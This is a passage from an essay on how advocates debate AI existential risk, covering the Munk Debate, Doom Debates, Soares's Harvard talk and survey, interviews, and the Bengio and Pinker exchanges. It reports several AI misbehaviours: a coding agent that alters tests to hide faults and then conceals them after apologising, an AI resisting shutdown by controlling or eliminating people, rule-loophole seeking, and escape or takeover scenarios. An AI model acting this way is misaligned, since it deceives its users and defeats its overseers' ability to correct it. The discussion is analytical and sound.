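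Von Wendt suspects that the true shift may have been larger. During a show of hands, he counted the people visible on camera behind the stage and got almost a tie. Griffiths did not seem to see a clear majority in the hall either. But nobody knows how the people behind the stage had voted at the start, and they may already have been more sceptical than the rest of the audience.

In a summary of an article in The Hub, the organisers' website also reported that "only 3 percent" of the audience had changed their opinions (Munk Debates, 2023). This confuses the net change with the share of people who changed their minds. If 10% of the audience had moved towards the resolution and 13% away from it, the net change would still be three points, but 23% would have changed their minds. To find out how many did, the organisers would need to match each person's two votes.

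The scoring also made the advocates' task harder. Two thirds of the audience agreed with them before anyone spoke, so they had only a third to win over, while LeCun and Mitchell could gain votes from those two thirds. Under these rules, speakers have a better chance of winning if most of the audience starts out disagreeing with them.

### How the two sides talked past each other

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who agreed with Bengio and Tegmark, wrote an analysis of the debate that he hoped critics would find fair. He identified five ways the speakers talked past each other.

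LeCun denied that there was an existential threat because he expected engineers to prevent it, while Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to acknowledge the threat so that engineers would prevent it. Byrnes compares this to how people talk about fires in a city. An outsider can say that fires hardly ever spread from street to street, while the fire chief thinks about the danger constantly, and they may agree on all the facts. Someone who accepted everything LeCun said could have voted either way, depending on whether they thought like the outsider or the fire chief.

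The speakers also kept returning to when dangerous AI would arrive and whether large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, would lead to it, although the resolution mentioned neither. Bengio and Tegmark thought superhuman AI might be 5 to 20 years away and saw language models as a good reason to think so. LeCun considered a similar timescale possible for human-level AI but expected it to come from other research, such as his own. Mitchell did not expect dangerous AI from either source in the foreseeable future. Byrnes points out that everybody would call a giant meteor on course to hit Earth an existential threat, even if it were not due until 2123.

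Von Wendt criticises his own side most on this point. He thought Bengio came close to conceding that the worry makes sense only if superhuman AI is less than 20 years away. But Bengio told Griffiths in an interview that work needed to start whether superhuman AI took three years or thirty, so the audience may have heard a weaker position than the one he holds. The numbers were also easy to misunderstand. Von Wendt first recorded Bengio's 10 to 50% as the probability of an existential catastrophe. A commenter writing as Bengio corrected him, saying the figure was for superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop.

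Byrnes also noticed that all four speakers, and the moderator, slipped from debating whether the risk exists to debating what governments should do about it. People can think alcoholism is a serious problem without wanting Prohibition back. Byrnes thinks the risk from AI is very large, but he was weakly against the ban on large training runs that some advocates had proposed. Audience members who disliked Tegmark's pause letter might have voted against the resolution for that reason.

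Mitchell said in both her opening and closing statements that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms such as misinformation and bias. Byrnes replies that by this logic every problem is a distraction from every other, and that the argument assumes the resolution is false. If AI has more than a 10% chance of causing extinction within 50 years, as he believes, it deserves attention even if that leaves less for other causes. Mitchell might say that limited attention should go to the harms we can already measure. That is a reasonable view about priorities, but it has no bearing on whether the threat exists.

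Byrnes's remaining complaint is about tone. He thinks both sides made real arguments but chose them partly to suggest which people were sensible. He thinks this probably helps in winning a debate but not in finding out what is true.

He then suggests what might change each critic's mind. He thinks LeCun's position depends mainly on his belief that he knows, in outline, how to build an obedient human-level AI. LeCun's answer to misuse is that good people will have more powerful AI than bad people. If a technical argument persuaded him that his design would fail, he would lose that answer too, because the good people's AI would not be obedient either.

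With Mitchell, Byrnes would start by arguing that nobody should be 99% sure about what a research field won't do in the next 30 years, and that 30 years is part of the foreseeable future. He would add that a machine could know what people value without valuing it, as some human sociopaths do, and that a danger can be plausible before anybody has a tested mathematical model of it. If telescopes showed alien spaceships getting closer every year, he says, we would take the danger seriously without a model. Mitchell could answer that the astronomers in his example can see the ships, and that she is waiting for similar evidence about superintelligence.

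The four speakers were unlikely to settle these points in 40 minutes. The disagreement with LeCun depends on the details of one design that most of the audience had never heard of.

### The case that the critics argued better

Von Wendt expected Bengio and Tegmark to win easily and still thinks they had much stronger arguments. He attributes the result to presentation. LeCun seemed moderate because his position was between Mitchell's complete dismissal and the advocates' alarm. The audience already knew the critics' rules of thumb, such as "people have always been afraid of technology", but the advocates' reasoning was new to most people. Von Wendt suggests that a pair with more varied views, such as Bengio and Yudkowsky, might do better, but he calls his explanation highly speculative.

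The critics may simply have had good arguments. MLST's *Munk Debate on AI* summarises a machine learning podcast in which Tim Scarfe and David Foster found the speakers' arguments largely speculative and said that Tegmark gave no credible mechanism by which AI would cause human extinction. Some people who share Tegmark's concern agree. One reader of Byrnes's analysis wanted the advocates to describe, step by step, how a catastrophe would happen. Another worried that people would find a flaw in any specific scenario and dismiss the whole risk. Both are partly right, and an advocate could reduce the problem by giving one concrete scenario and saying that it is only an example.

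A commenter on von Wendt's post thought LeCun and Mitchell made the best points, including that AI will probably help with other existential risks, and wished the organisers had not invited Tegmark. But the commenter ended up closer to Bengio's position, because Bengio offered a few good new points while the critics made only points the commenter already knew and accepted. So a listener can think one side argued better and still move towards the other, and the closing vote measures only the movement.

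Von Wendt's contrast between research on one side and rules of thumb on the other also met an objection. In the replies to his post on another forum, a reader pointed out that Tegmark had prepared the audience for his claim about AI by describing the growing power of weapons, from sticks to guns to bombs. The answer was that Tegmark used this history only to set up his argument, not as evidence that AI would be dangerous. The distinction is real, but few people would notice it in a six-minute speech.

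### How the resolution and the rules affect the vote

On 14 November 2023, according to The Soho Forum (2023), the philosopher Susan Schneider defended the resolution that AI threatens the survival of humanity and that government must actively address the threat. Reason's *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* names her opponent as Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur. The resolution combines a factual claim with a policy, a confusion Byrnes also noticed at the Munk Debate. Someone who fears extinction but distrusts regulators has to vote no, along with people who think the danger is imaginary, so the opponent can win by defeating either half.

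Mitchell debated the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wrote *Human Compatible*, on a Munk podcast under a different resolution. That resolution, from Munk Debates' *The quest for true AI is one of the great existential risks*, ranks AI among the greatest dangers of our time. Listeners could reject it and still think AI is fairly dangerous, so Mitchell had less to prove than in Toronto.

Results also depend on whether the audience can vote "undecided". Vice's *How to Turn People Cynical About Artificial Intelligence* describes a debate on the motion "Don't Trust The Promises of Artificial Intelligence" that offered this option. At the start, 30% supported the motion, 41% opposed it and 29% were undecided. The reporter opposed the motion at first but had changed votes, and possibly sides, by the end. Including an "undecided" option favours speakers who can explain the subject to people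 who know little about it. The Munk audience had to choose a side, so the opening vote could not distinguish a slight leaning from a firm belief.

Some events called debates have a theme instead of a resolution. The American Museum of Natural History's *Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate Videos* (2026) include a panel on "The Rise and Reckoning of AI", which the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson hosted. This format suits people who explain well and want to find common ground. It's less useful for an advocate who wants a critic to answer a particular argument, because panellists can choose which points to address.

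### Doom Debates

The stated mission of Shapira's show, *Doom Debates*, is to raise awareness of imminent extinction from AI and to build institutions for better debate. He both hosts and debates, so he chooses the topics and asks most of the questions. But his guests have much more time than a speaker on a stage.

One guest, who talked with Shapira for almost two hours, was Prakash Narayanan, a former investment banker who posts about AI to nearly 60,000 followers on X. Narayanan expects AI to start improving itself within a year and thinks it may already be smarter than any individual human, but Shapira reports Narayanan's p(doom) by 2050 as "literally zero". Narayanan argues that no single system can take control of the future, because AI is a multiplayer game in which somebody has to pay for every data centre. He calls stories of such a takeover "perpetual motion machines" because they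 leave out how much money and time it takes to build things.

Early in the conversation, Narayanan put his p(doom) at 0%, or "maybe 5% on the high end". Shapira says in the introduction that Narayanan sees a 5% chance that every human body will be replaced by a silicon one by 2050, but does not count this as doom. If that is the same 5%, part of their disagreement is about what "doom" means. An advocate who asks for a p(doom) should therefore ask what it includes before arguing about it. Narayanan also says that most of humanity and all economists agree with him. A two-hour conversation leaves time to challenge a claim like that, which would probably go unanswered on a stage.

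The economics writer Noah Smith has also debated Shapira, who put Smith's p(doom) of 0.1% in the episode's title. If doom means that everybody dies, a 0.1% chance of it equals about eight million expected deaths, so somebody with Smith's estimate can consistently support spending a lot on prevention. A debater could usefully ask Smith how he arrived at the number and how much prevention it justifies, whereas Narayanan, whose estimate is zero, would have to be persuaded that the danger exists.

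On 6 June 2026, at the LessOnline conference in Berkeley, Shapira tried a much faster format copied from *Surrounded*, a series by the media company Jubilee in which one person debates a circle of opponents in turn (Shapira, 2026). He defended three claims for 15 minutes each: that "godlike" superintelligence is coming soon, that people won't align the first such systems, and that even aligned superintelligence would lead to a deadly struggle between its owners. Anyone could challenge him, and his producer called the next challenger when half the audience raised flags.

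There were ten turns in under 40 minutes. The argument about timing became mostly a dispute over what counts as "soon". The first challenger did not expect superintelligence before 2032, and Shapira replied that 2032 was soon. He later told another challenger that even 2050 would be "pretty soon". On alignment, a challenger, Ishan, asked why an AI that starts training with no goals would end up wanting to kill people and hide it. Shapira answered with an analogy to the origin of life, in which self-replicating systems eventually spread everywhere. Ishan said Shapira was assuming what he needed to show, and the flags went up while Shapira was replying.

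The claim about aligned superintelligence produced the best exchange, because several challengers pursued the same objection. A single opponent in a normal debate might have moved on after Shapira's first answer. William argued that the leading laboratories are months ahead of most others and that Shapira himself expects AI to improve itself very quickly, so the first aligned system would have time to stop dangerous rivals. Ishan doubted that everybody could ever get such a system. When Marius pressed the point, Shapira said he was assuming at least five rival powers with aligned systems, and admitted that he could "go either way" on whether the leader's advantage would grow. He added that he expected alignment to fail anyway, so this claim was for people who think researchers will solve it.

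This format rewards challengers who make a clear, interesting point within a minute or two. It is worse for arguments that need some preparation, since the audience can end a turn before the reply. The flags are also hard to interpret. Shapira told the challengers not to take them personally, because people might be objecting to his own answers. Nobody voted on the three claims before and after the session, so it shows which exchanges the audience wanted to continue but is weak evidence of whom the audience believed. Shapira restates a challenger's argument and checks that he has understood it before he answers, a habit that would improve other debates.

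### Whether watching a debate changes opinions

The Munk organisers had no comparison group, so their vote can't separate the effect of the arguments from everything else that happened before people answered the email. A controlled test would randomly assign some people to watch a debate and others to watch something else, then ask both groups the same questions.

The closest controlled evidence is from Schmid and colleagues' experiments, in which watching a denier argue lowered people's opinion of a vaccine. Support also fell slightly at the Munk debate, where an audience that mostly accepted the claim heard the case against it, perhaps at length for the first time.

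There are good reasons not to rely on this comparison. The students were judging an invented vaccine, whereas many people who bought tickets to hear four AI scientists probably had views already. The speakers in Toronto also changed the subject, which the speakers in the experiments could not do. And when people in an audience become less worried about AI, the vote doesn't show whether they were misled or corrected a mistake.

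### Before accepting an invitation

An advocate can apply the five questions about formats to a live debate by reading the organiser's rules. The resolution controls the topic more than the time limits do, so the advocate could ask for one that makes a single claim, specifies a period of years and leaves out policy. Listeners can't check figures during the event, as the confusion over Bengio's estimate shows, so each side could publish its numbers and sources beforehand. An audience that already agrees with the advocate leaves few people to persuade, and a vote may then record a loss. Preparation takes a lot of time, especially for an opponent like LeCun, who has a technical proposal of his own. The worry about raising a critic's standing hardly applies to him, since he has won the Turing Award. A full video preserves the arguments, but news reports are likely to repeat the vote, so the advocate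 should ask the organisers to publish how many people voted each time.

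## Interviews, talks and moderated conversations

An advocate who gives an interview has no opponent. The host asks what listeners would ask if they could, and can ask again when an answer is vague. Coleman Hughes hosted a conversation with Yudkowsky, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Hughes opened by asking why AI would destroy us when "ChatGPT seems pretty nice", according to the transcript on Aaronson's blog. Many onlookers have this doubt, but few critics would raise it in a debate because it sounds uninformed.

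In return, the host decides what the conversation is about. In *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025), Ross Douthat questions Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts very rapid AI progress. The *New York Times* gave the interview the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination", and Douthat asks early on when Skynet, the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films, will be operational. A guest who wants to explain instrumental convergence then has to address the killer robots first. The printed version is an edited transcript, and the newspaper recommends listening to the original.

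In *Is AI Really Going to Kill Us All?*, from the conservative think tank American Compass, "a skeptical Oren" presses Yudkowsky and Soares on whether safeguards are possible and how to weigh the costs of stopping. Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) introduces Soares by saying that not everyone is convinced, but that we should hear him out if there is even a chance he's right. This makes the guest's task easier, because he only has to show that the danger isn't negligible.

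### The Harvard survey

On 11 March 2026, Soares spoke at the Harvard Science Center about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, moderated, and he and Soares surveyed the audience before and after. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) gives the results.

Soares talked for about 13 minutes, Kestin questioned him for about 35, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin had collected counterarguments beforehand from colleagues and from people who work on AI safety. One was that language models learn from human writing, so they may understand human goals and values better than earlier kinds of AI would have. The event was more demanding than an ordinary book talk, but nobody on stage was trying to win the argument against Soares.

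*Nate Soares makes the case against artificial superintelligence* (2026), in MIT's student newspaper *The Tech*, describes Soares's talk. He began with a story about mad scientists who breed highly intelligent razor crabs and plan to let them run factories and weapons. He used the crabs to illustrate his point that companies train AI systems without designing what goes on inside them. He then argued that training rewards measurable stand-ins for what people want. Evolution gave humans a desire for sex, which used to produce children, but contraception now lets people satisfy that desire without having any. Similarly, a coding program told to fix a fault may change the tests that detect it. If the user complains, Soares said, the program apologises and sometimes does it again but hides it better.

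The survey asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%". They also said how confident they were and whether they agreed with the CAIS statement on extinction. Everyone answered anonymously through a web link or QR code. Of the roughly 180 people who came, 129 answered before the event and 113 afterwards, and Kestin and Soares could match both answers for 89.

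The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The mean, calculated from the middle of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people moved up, six moved down and 54 stayed in the same range. The abstract gives the rise in the median as 50% to 70%, which sounds much larger than the change was for most people, because a median can jump a whole range when only a few people cross the boundary.

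| How much people had heard before | People | Moved up | Stayed | Moved down | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

The groups in the table account for only 28 of the 29 people who moved up, so the remaining person, who had heard nothing about the subject before, must have moved up too. The groups gave similar estimates before the event, but afterwards people who knew less about the subject gave higher estimates than people who knew more.

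Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have got more out of the counterarguments, such as the one about language models. But only two experts moved, both down. The paper gives a likelihood ratio of 4 to 1 in favour of a real decline, meaning the data are four times as likely if experts only ever move down as if both directions are equally common. For the newcomers, nine of whom moved up and none down, the ratio is 512 to 1 in favour of a real rise.

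Confidence also rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, with the largest increase (0.80) among those who had heard a little. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people were updating their beliefs. It could also mean that an hour with one persuasive speaker made newcomers more confident than they should be, and the survey can't show which explanation is right.

The audience was far from typical. Harvard (2026) advertised the event with the words "The scramble to create superhuman AI has put us on the path to extinction". Before Soares spoke, 93% of the matched participants agreed with the CAIS statement, against about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. After the event, 96% agreed, and the share who strongly agreed had risen from 73% to 85%. The researchers don't know how a skeptical audience would have responded.

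Forty people answered the survey before the event but not the one after it. They may have lost interest or disliked what they heard. If none of them changed their minds, the mean rise across everyone who answered the first survey would be about 4.4 points instead of 6.4. To cancel the rise, those forty would have had to drop by about 14 points on average, which seems unlikely.

The lack of a control group matters less here than it did for the Munk vote, because little else can change an opinion in one hour. But a control group would help to separate the effect of Soares's arguments from the effect of answering the same question twice, or of feeling pressure to give the answer an admired speaker has just said is right. Anonymity reduces that pressure but doesn't remove it. Kestin and Soares also asked about prior knowledge only after the event, so some people may have judged that they had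 known little because they had just learned a lot. Nobody surveyed the audience again weeks later.

Soares, the speaker, and Kestin, the moderator, wrote the paper. They published the question wording and discuss most of these limits. Still, the result would be more convincing if researchers with no stake in it repeated the survey with other speakers, including a critic.

### Which questions drew a clear answer

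Bateman and Soares (2025) discuss the same book in *Will AI Kill Us All?*, an episode of a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace podcast. The host, Jon Bateman, works on technology and international affairs, and his questions drew on foreign policy. He compared a rogue AI to a cartel and a ban on superintelligence to nuclear arms control.

Soares was clearest on why an AI would kill people. He said developers tune the numbers inside a system without understanding the result, so it can end up with drives that nobody intended. He argued that instrumental convergence would then lead it to compete with us for resources, and compared this to builders destroying an ants' nest while putting up a skyscraper. Bateman restated the point using the example of animals that die out because people use their land. Soares agreed and added, "The problem is not malice. The problem is utter indifference."

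Soares said superintelligence could arrive this year or in ten years and probably won't take twenty, but exactly when is "very hard to call". Bateman asked what should move somebody from "maybe" to "yes", and Soares said to watch for AI that acts on its own initiative in difficult tasks over long periods. This gives doubters something to check, but it only tests whether AI is becoming more capable. LeCun, for example, expects capable AI but disputes that it will want to dominate anyone, so he could see the behavior Soares described without changing his view.

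Soares's weakest answer was on safety research. Bateman said many researchers are trying to read an AI's internal workings or find ways to supervise very capable systems, and asked, "What are those people missing? Why won't that work?" Soares replied that these researchers would themselves welcome a halt. He said that if they think there is a 25% chance that everyone dies, they are describing a bridge that any city would close. He promised to explain why he thought 25% was too low, but the conversation moved on to why company heads consider the race inevitable, and he never did.

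Soares had given part of an answer earlier, when he said that researchers can safely test a method only on AI that is too weak to escape, and that the method then has to work the first time on AI that could. This explains why a failure would be final and is a reason to be cautious about every method, but it doesn't show that any particular one will fail. He was more specific at Harvard six months later, when he was asked about explainable AI, the attempt to work out how a system reaches its conclusions. The Tech reports that he said progress was too slow to keep up with new systems, a claim that a critic can dispute with evidence.

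Soares makes a similar comparison at the start of an interview for The Great Simplification (2025). Engineers admit that their aeroplane has no landing gear but say they have an 80% chance of building it in flight, and nobody would board. The comparison is effective for a listener who already accepts that the chance of failure is about 20%. It won't persuade one who thinks the landing gear is already there, and Bateman asked the question that such a listener would ask.

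Ezra Klein, a *New York Times* columnist, similarly asked Yudkowsky why developers couldn't keep correcting AI gradually, suggesting that they can already make it do roughly what they want most of the time. Listeners who largely agree with Yudkowsky were divided over his performance. Some thought Klein had drawn out a version of the case that outsiders could follow. Others complained that Yudkowsky answered with analogies whose relevance was hard to see, and that his comparison with evolution works only for people who already think in those terms. One thought he was better in longer interviews, where he had time to explain the intermediate steps, while another thought he was less clear in live interviews than in writing.

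Bateman asked Soares why the police, intelligence agencies and armies couldn't deal with a rogue AI as they do with criminals and terrorists. Soares accepted that people might recover from some early escapes. He argued that people are less careful than they expect to be, and recalled being told years ago that nobody would ever connect an AI to the internet. He said that beyond some level of ability "there's no coming back", but didn't say where that level was or how anyone would recognise it.

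The exchange about enforcement shows how a host can draw out a guest's position by following up. Bateman asked what would happen if a country building superintelligence had nuclear weapons. Soares said good diplomacy should prevent a war, and that sabotage should come before force, as with Stuxnet, the virus that the United States and Israel reportedly used against Iran's nuclear programme. As a last resort, he thought, countries should make clear that they would defend themselves, since a superintelligence would be worse than a nuclear war. Bateman put this more bluntly, saying that half the world dying is better than all of it dying, and that one has to hope a limited strike stays limited. Soares answered, "Right, and maybe you start with the Stuxnet virus first." Bateman pointed out that sabotage had only delayed Iran, and that the United States and Israel later attacked it. Soares never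 said whether he would bomb a nuclear power's data centre, but listeners could work out most of the answer, and a critic could fairly quote the exchange.

### A host who already agrees

Claire Berlinski, a journalist with an Oxford doctorate in international relations, holds a weekly online symposium for readers of her publication, *The Cosmopolitan Globalist*. In the description of *Talking AI Doom with Dr. Claire Berlinski & Friends*, a recording of one where he was the guest, Shapira wonders whether her "sharp, skeptical audience" will agree that p(doom) is high. Berlinski herself needed no persuading, and said within minutes that if people build an AI vastly more intelligent than all of humanity, "our default position should be that we are doomed".

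She told Shapira that she would interrupt often because she sees people struggle with the argument and wanted to get it into a form that works quickly, so the session was partly a rehearsal. Shapira, whose own p(doom) is 50%, agreed that "default" was a good way to put it. He compared building superintelligence to launching a rocket before anyone has mastered rocketry, saying that so many things have to go right that the rocket will probably explode. A participant then objected that "by default we are doomed" might be obscure to people who hadn't thought about the subject, and suggested asking how things went for the orangutans.

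That correction is useful because it came from an audience member while Shapira could still change his explanation. A debater learns which sentence lost people only afterwards, if at all. The session ran for more than 80 minutes and also covered limits on energy, whether a superintelligence would have morals, and rivalry with China. The idea that humans and AI could evolve together came up twice, so at least that objection seems to have needed more than one answer. About the last 15 minutes covered why people who accept the danger don't act, and contacting elected representatives. A sceptical host would probably have spent that time on whether the danger is real.

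### "The AI Doc"

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* (2026) is an interview documentary in which the director, Daniel Roher, plays the worried non-specialist. His wife was six months pregnant when he began it, and he asks his interviewees whether this is a terrible time to have a child. Shapira discussed the film with Ted Tremper, one of its producers, and Tristan Harris, who appears in it. Harris is president of the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns against harmful uses of technology, and was the main subject of *The Social Dilemma*, a Netflix documentary about social media.

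After that film, Harris became friends with the directors and a producer of *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, and the idea came out of those friendships. He says that after the release of ChatGPT, people inside AI companies called to ask for help raising awareness, and he told these friends that he would love to see a film that made the situation clear. He wants it to reach people in Kentucky, Louisiana and Kansas, whose daily experience of AI is a helpful chatbot. Tremper persuaded Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and dozens of other industry leaders to appear, which few debate organisers could do.

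Editing makes a film quick and forceful. In one clip that Shapira played, Roher says that Yudkowsky's fear is the collapse of humanity, and Yudkowsky corrects him: "Not the collapse, the abrupt extermination." Roher asks about having a child, and Harris replies that he knows people working on AI risk who don't expect their children to reach high school. All of this takes under half a minute. Harris's remark is memorable, but he gives no reason for their expectation, and nobody in the clip has time to ask for one. A listener to Bateman's interview can notice that Soares didn't answer a question, whereas a film editor can cut both the question and the pause after it.

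Shapira worries that the film's effect won't last. He says many people hear such discussions, agree, call them food for thought and forget about them. The filmmakers set up a website that asks viewers to demand a say in decisions about AI, and the number who use it would be a better sign of lasting interest than applause. Tremper describes watching the film with his father, who leaned forward, said "Wow" and, in Tremper's view, fully understood it. This is weak evidence, since Tremper produced the film and was sitting beside his father.

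### The five questions for an interview

An interviewer controls the time and the topic, so an advocate should listen to earlier episodes before accepting an invitation. Interviewers are likely to ask again, as Bateman and Klein did, why ordinary safety research won't be enough, so an advocate should prepare an answer that names a method and explains where it fails. A guest can also ask for a long slot, which leaves time to explain the reasoning behind an answer.

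Hosts can rarely check a figure while they are talking. Soares told Bateman that about 49% of the field sees a greater than 10% chance that AI kills us all. The median expert in the 2023 survey put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at only 5%. Both numbers can be accurate, because surveys word the question differently, but a listener who hears only the first gets a more alarming picture, so an advocate could give both.

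The audience depends heavily on the host. People who came to hear Soares at Harvard mostly agreed with him already, while Bateman's foreign-policy listeners and American Compass's conservative ones probably include more people who have never considered the claim. In the Harvard survey, people who had heard little about the subject changed their views most, which is a reason to prefer invitations that reach new audiences over another appearance on a friendly show.

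An interview usually takes less preparation than a debate, because there is no opponent to study, and it doesn't risk raising a critic's standing. The host may even add to the guest's standing, as Bateman did by calling the book important. But a good interviewer can expose a gap in the guest's argument, and nobody else is on stage to share the blame.

The published record also needs checking. In Carnegie's machine-generated transcript, Soares calls a Turing Award winner "the most head to living scientist", where he presumably said "most cited". The Tech places MIRI at the University of California, Berkeley, although it is an independent nonprofit based in the city. Its report also omits Kestin's counterargument about language models, one of the better objections to the razor crabs example. An advocate can offer to proofread a transcript, or ask a film crew for permission to publish the full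 interview once the film is out.

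## Written rebuttals and open letters

An advocate who replies in writing can take a week, quote the critic's exact words and link to the evidence, while a podcast guest has seconds to answer. But readers can't interrupt to ask for a missing step, so a gap in the argument can remain until another writer points it out. Some advocates answer many critics at once in a catalogue of objections, others write to one critic by name, and some keep a set of answers online for anyone with a question.

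### Bengio's catalogue

In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), Bengio replied to the reasons people had given him for not worrying. He had argued with his friend LeCun many more times since the Munk Debate, and he was chairing an international scientific report on AI safety with more than 70 experts. He grouped the arguments by who holds them, under headings that mostly begin "For those who think".

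His general answer to nearly all of them is that nobody knows how to make an AI smarter than humans behave as its developers intend, and the stakes are enormous, so people should want very strong evidence before they conclude that there is nothing to worry about. Under that standard, he only has to show that an objection leaves room for doubt. This works against somebody who puts the risk at zero, but less well against somebody who puts it at 1% and would rather spend the money on climate change. The most common reason in Rethink Priorities' survey was that other problems matter more.

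| Objection | Bengio's reply |
|---|---|
| Human-level AI is impossible or centuries away | What matters is what a system can do. Whether it is conscious or has "true" intelligence is a distraction. |
| AI will match humans but go no further | An AI as good as the best AI researchers could run as hundreds of thousands of copies and speed up its own field. |
| Superintelligence will be kind to us | An AI that wants to stay switched on has a reason to control us or get rid of us, and a few people might give it that goal on purpose. |
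| Slowing down would delay the benefits | A cure for cancer can come a bit later if hurrying puts everyone's life at risk. |

Bengio gives more space to the objection about timing, which is that governments need not regulate human-level AI because it does not exist yet and nobody can know what it will look like. He answers that one more trick on top of current methods might be enough to produce it, and that laws, regulators and treaties take years or decades to set up. That is a good reply to the people who told Rethink Priorities "not yet". But both of his reasons are about when the technology will arrive, and the objection is also about what it will be. LeCun makes this point with his comparison to turbojets in 1930: rules written before anyone has a design may not fit the design that arrives. Bengio could have replied that some measures, such as a regulator with technical staff, would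 be useful whatever the design, but he did not.

The same passage is also dated. In 2024, Bengio agreed that chatbots did not reason or plan as well as people, and thought the missing breakthrough would combine GPT-4's knowledge with the planning of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go. An advocate who repeated that concession today would grant critics more than the evidence requires.

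Another objection is that companies will only build well-behaved AI, because unsafe products are bad for business, and that existing laws will deal with the exceptions. Bengio cites fossil fuel companies and thalidomide, a drug that caused birth defects, as cases where profit conflicted with the public interest. A critic could use thalidomide against him, since governments responded with stricter drug testing, which is how Pinker expects technology to become safe.

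Bengio's better argument is about rules in general. Suppose a company gives an AI a goal and a set of safety rules in ordinary language. If the AI can't easily achieve the goal while obeying the rules, it has to search for a way that breaks no rule as written. A capable searcher tends to find readings that the rule writers never intended, as corporate lawyers do with tax law. Legislators patch the law after each loophole, but Bengio doubts that we would get many rounds of patching with a superintelligence, which is why testing and correcting might stop working.

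It would persuade Mitchell less. She could say that a system that understands language well would know the intended meaning of S. Bengio needs the further claim that an AI might know this and still follow only the letter of the rules. The break-in at Hugging Face looks like an example, though Kaplan would answer that the rules in that case were limited because OpenAI had switched off the relevant safeguards.

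Bengio names hardly any of the people whose arguments he answers. That keeps the essay courteous and makes it useful to many readers, but any critic can say that the argument being answered isn't theirs.

### A challenge and a refusal

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, instead challenged a single critic. On 20 September 2026 he told Steven Pinker on X that he had done enough "calling us paranoid and preposterous" and should now defend his position against somebody who would push back. Alexander offered to debate "anywhere, anytime". Podcasters and debating societies sent Alexander many offers to host, and he later said he felt a little bad for unintentionally harassing Pinker.

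Six days later, Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, published in the online magazine Quillette. He said he would "delope", a duelling term for firing into the ground. He called formal debates with an audience vote a spectator sport, arguing that they reduce a complex issue to two sides, favour zingers, become contests for dominance, and depend on who happens to be in the audience. He had taken part in only one, which he and the writer Matt Ridley won against Malcolm Gladwell and Alain de Botton, and recalled that Gladwell opened by calling his hair effeminate. Alexander had also wanted to bet money on the outcome, but Pinker replied that bets should be about predictions people can verify, not about who persuades an audience.

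The Munk Debate supports at least two of Pinker's complaints, since its audience leaned to one side from the start and its resolution blurred what the speakers disagreed about. But his complaints apply to staged debates with audience votes, not to long recorded conversations with a host who knows the subject.

In a reply on his blog, Alexander agreed that live debates are bad for finding the truth and said he had not proposed one for that purpose. He thought Pinker's public writing had been dishonourable, and he wanted to read it back to him on a stage and ask "Really? Really?" after each sentence.

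### Pinker's case and what the answers settle

Alexander agreed to answer the arguments in Pinker's letter in order. The first is about intelligence. Pinker thinks advocates treat it as an amount of power, on a scale that runs from animals to dull people, clever people, AI and finally a superintelligence that knows everything. He argues that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting.

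The Harvard psychologist also thinks scenarios such as the paperclip maximiser, an AI that destroys humanity to make more paperclips, confuse intelligence with a wish to dominate, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, which draws on a report in The Decoder. By its account, he takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly constrained AI agents seriously, thinks doom scenarios do nothing to reduce those dangers, and wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight, accountability and human control.

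Pinker also admitted that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and had not foreseen how recklessly AI companies would release them. The second admission matters more for the argument, because reckless companies would skip the testing and correcting he relied on in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). An advocate could ask him, without mentioning superintelligence, how much of that argument still holds.

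On intelligence, Alexander replies that he needs only the everyday sense in which GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3. He argues that if each version is smarter than the last, some later one will be smarter than people, and that nobody has given a convincing reason why progress should stop just before that point. He adds evidence that mental abilities correlate. Psychologists call this pattern in humans *g*, the basis of IQ tests, and Pinker himself has written about it. Researchers have found similar patterns in rats, primates and birds. For AI, Alexander cites a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in models' benchmark scores. He accepts that today's systems are "spiky", better than people at some things and worse at others, but expects even their weakest abilities to surpass ours as progress continues.

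He also borrows a joke from a 2017 spoof paper by Garfinkel and colleagues, which argues that machines can never be larger than humans because size has many dimensions and a snake, for example, is long but not tall. A cruise ship is still bigger than a person, so a word can be vague in close cases and clear in extreme ones.

This addresses the claim that superintelligence makes no sense because intelligence has many parts. A system that beat people at every mental task would be superintelligent whether or not one number could measure its intelligence, and it would not have to be omniscient. How far AI will advance is a separate question. The 80% figure describes existing models, which companies have mostly improved in the same way, by making them bigger and training them on more data. It shows that the abilities measured by benchmarks have risen together, but it is weaker evidence about abilities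 that nobody tests.

The rats and the cruise ship are also irrelevant to Pinker's remark about observation and experiment. A superintelligence designing a new pathogen might still have to grow it and test it. That would make a takeover slower and easier to notice, which lowers the risk of a sudden catastrophe but not of a gradual one. An advocate could reply that humans also learn only by observation and experiment, yet have driven other species extinct.

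### The dispute of 2022

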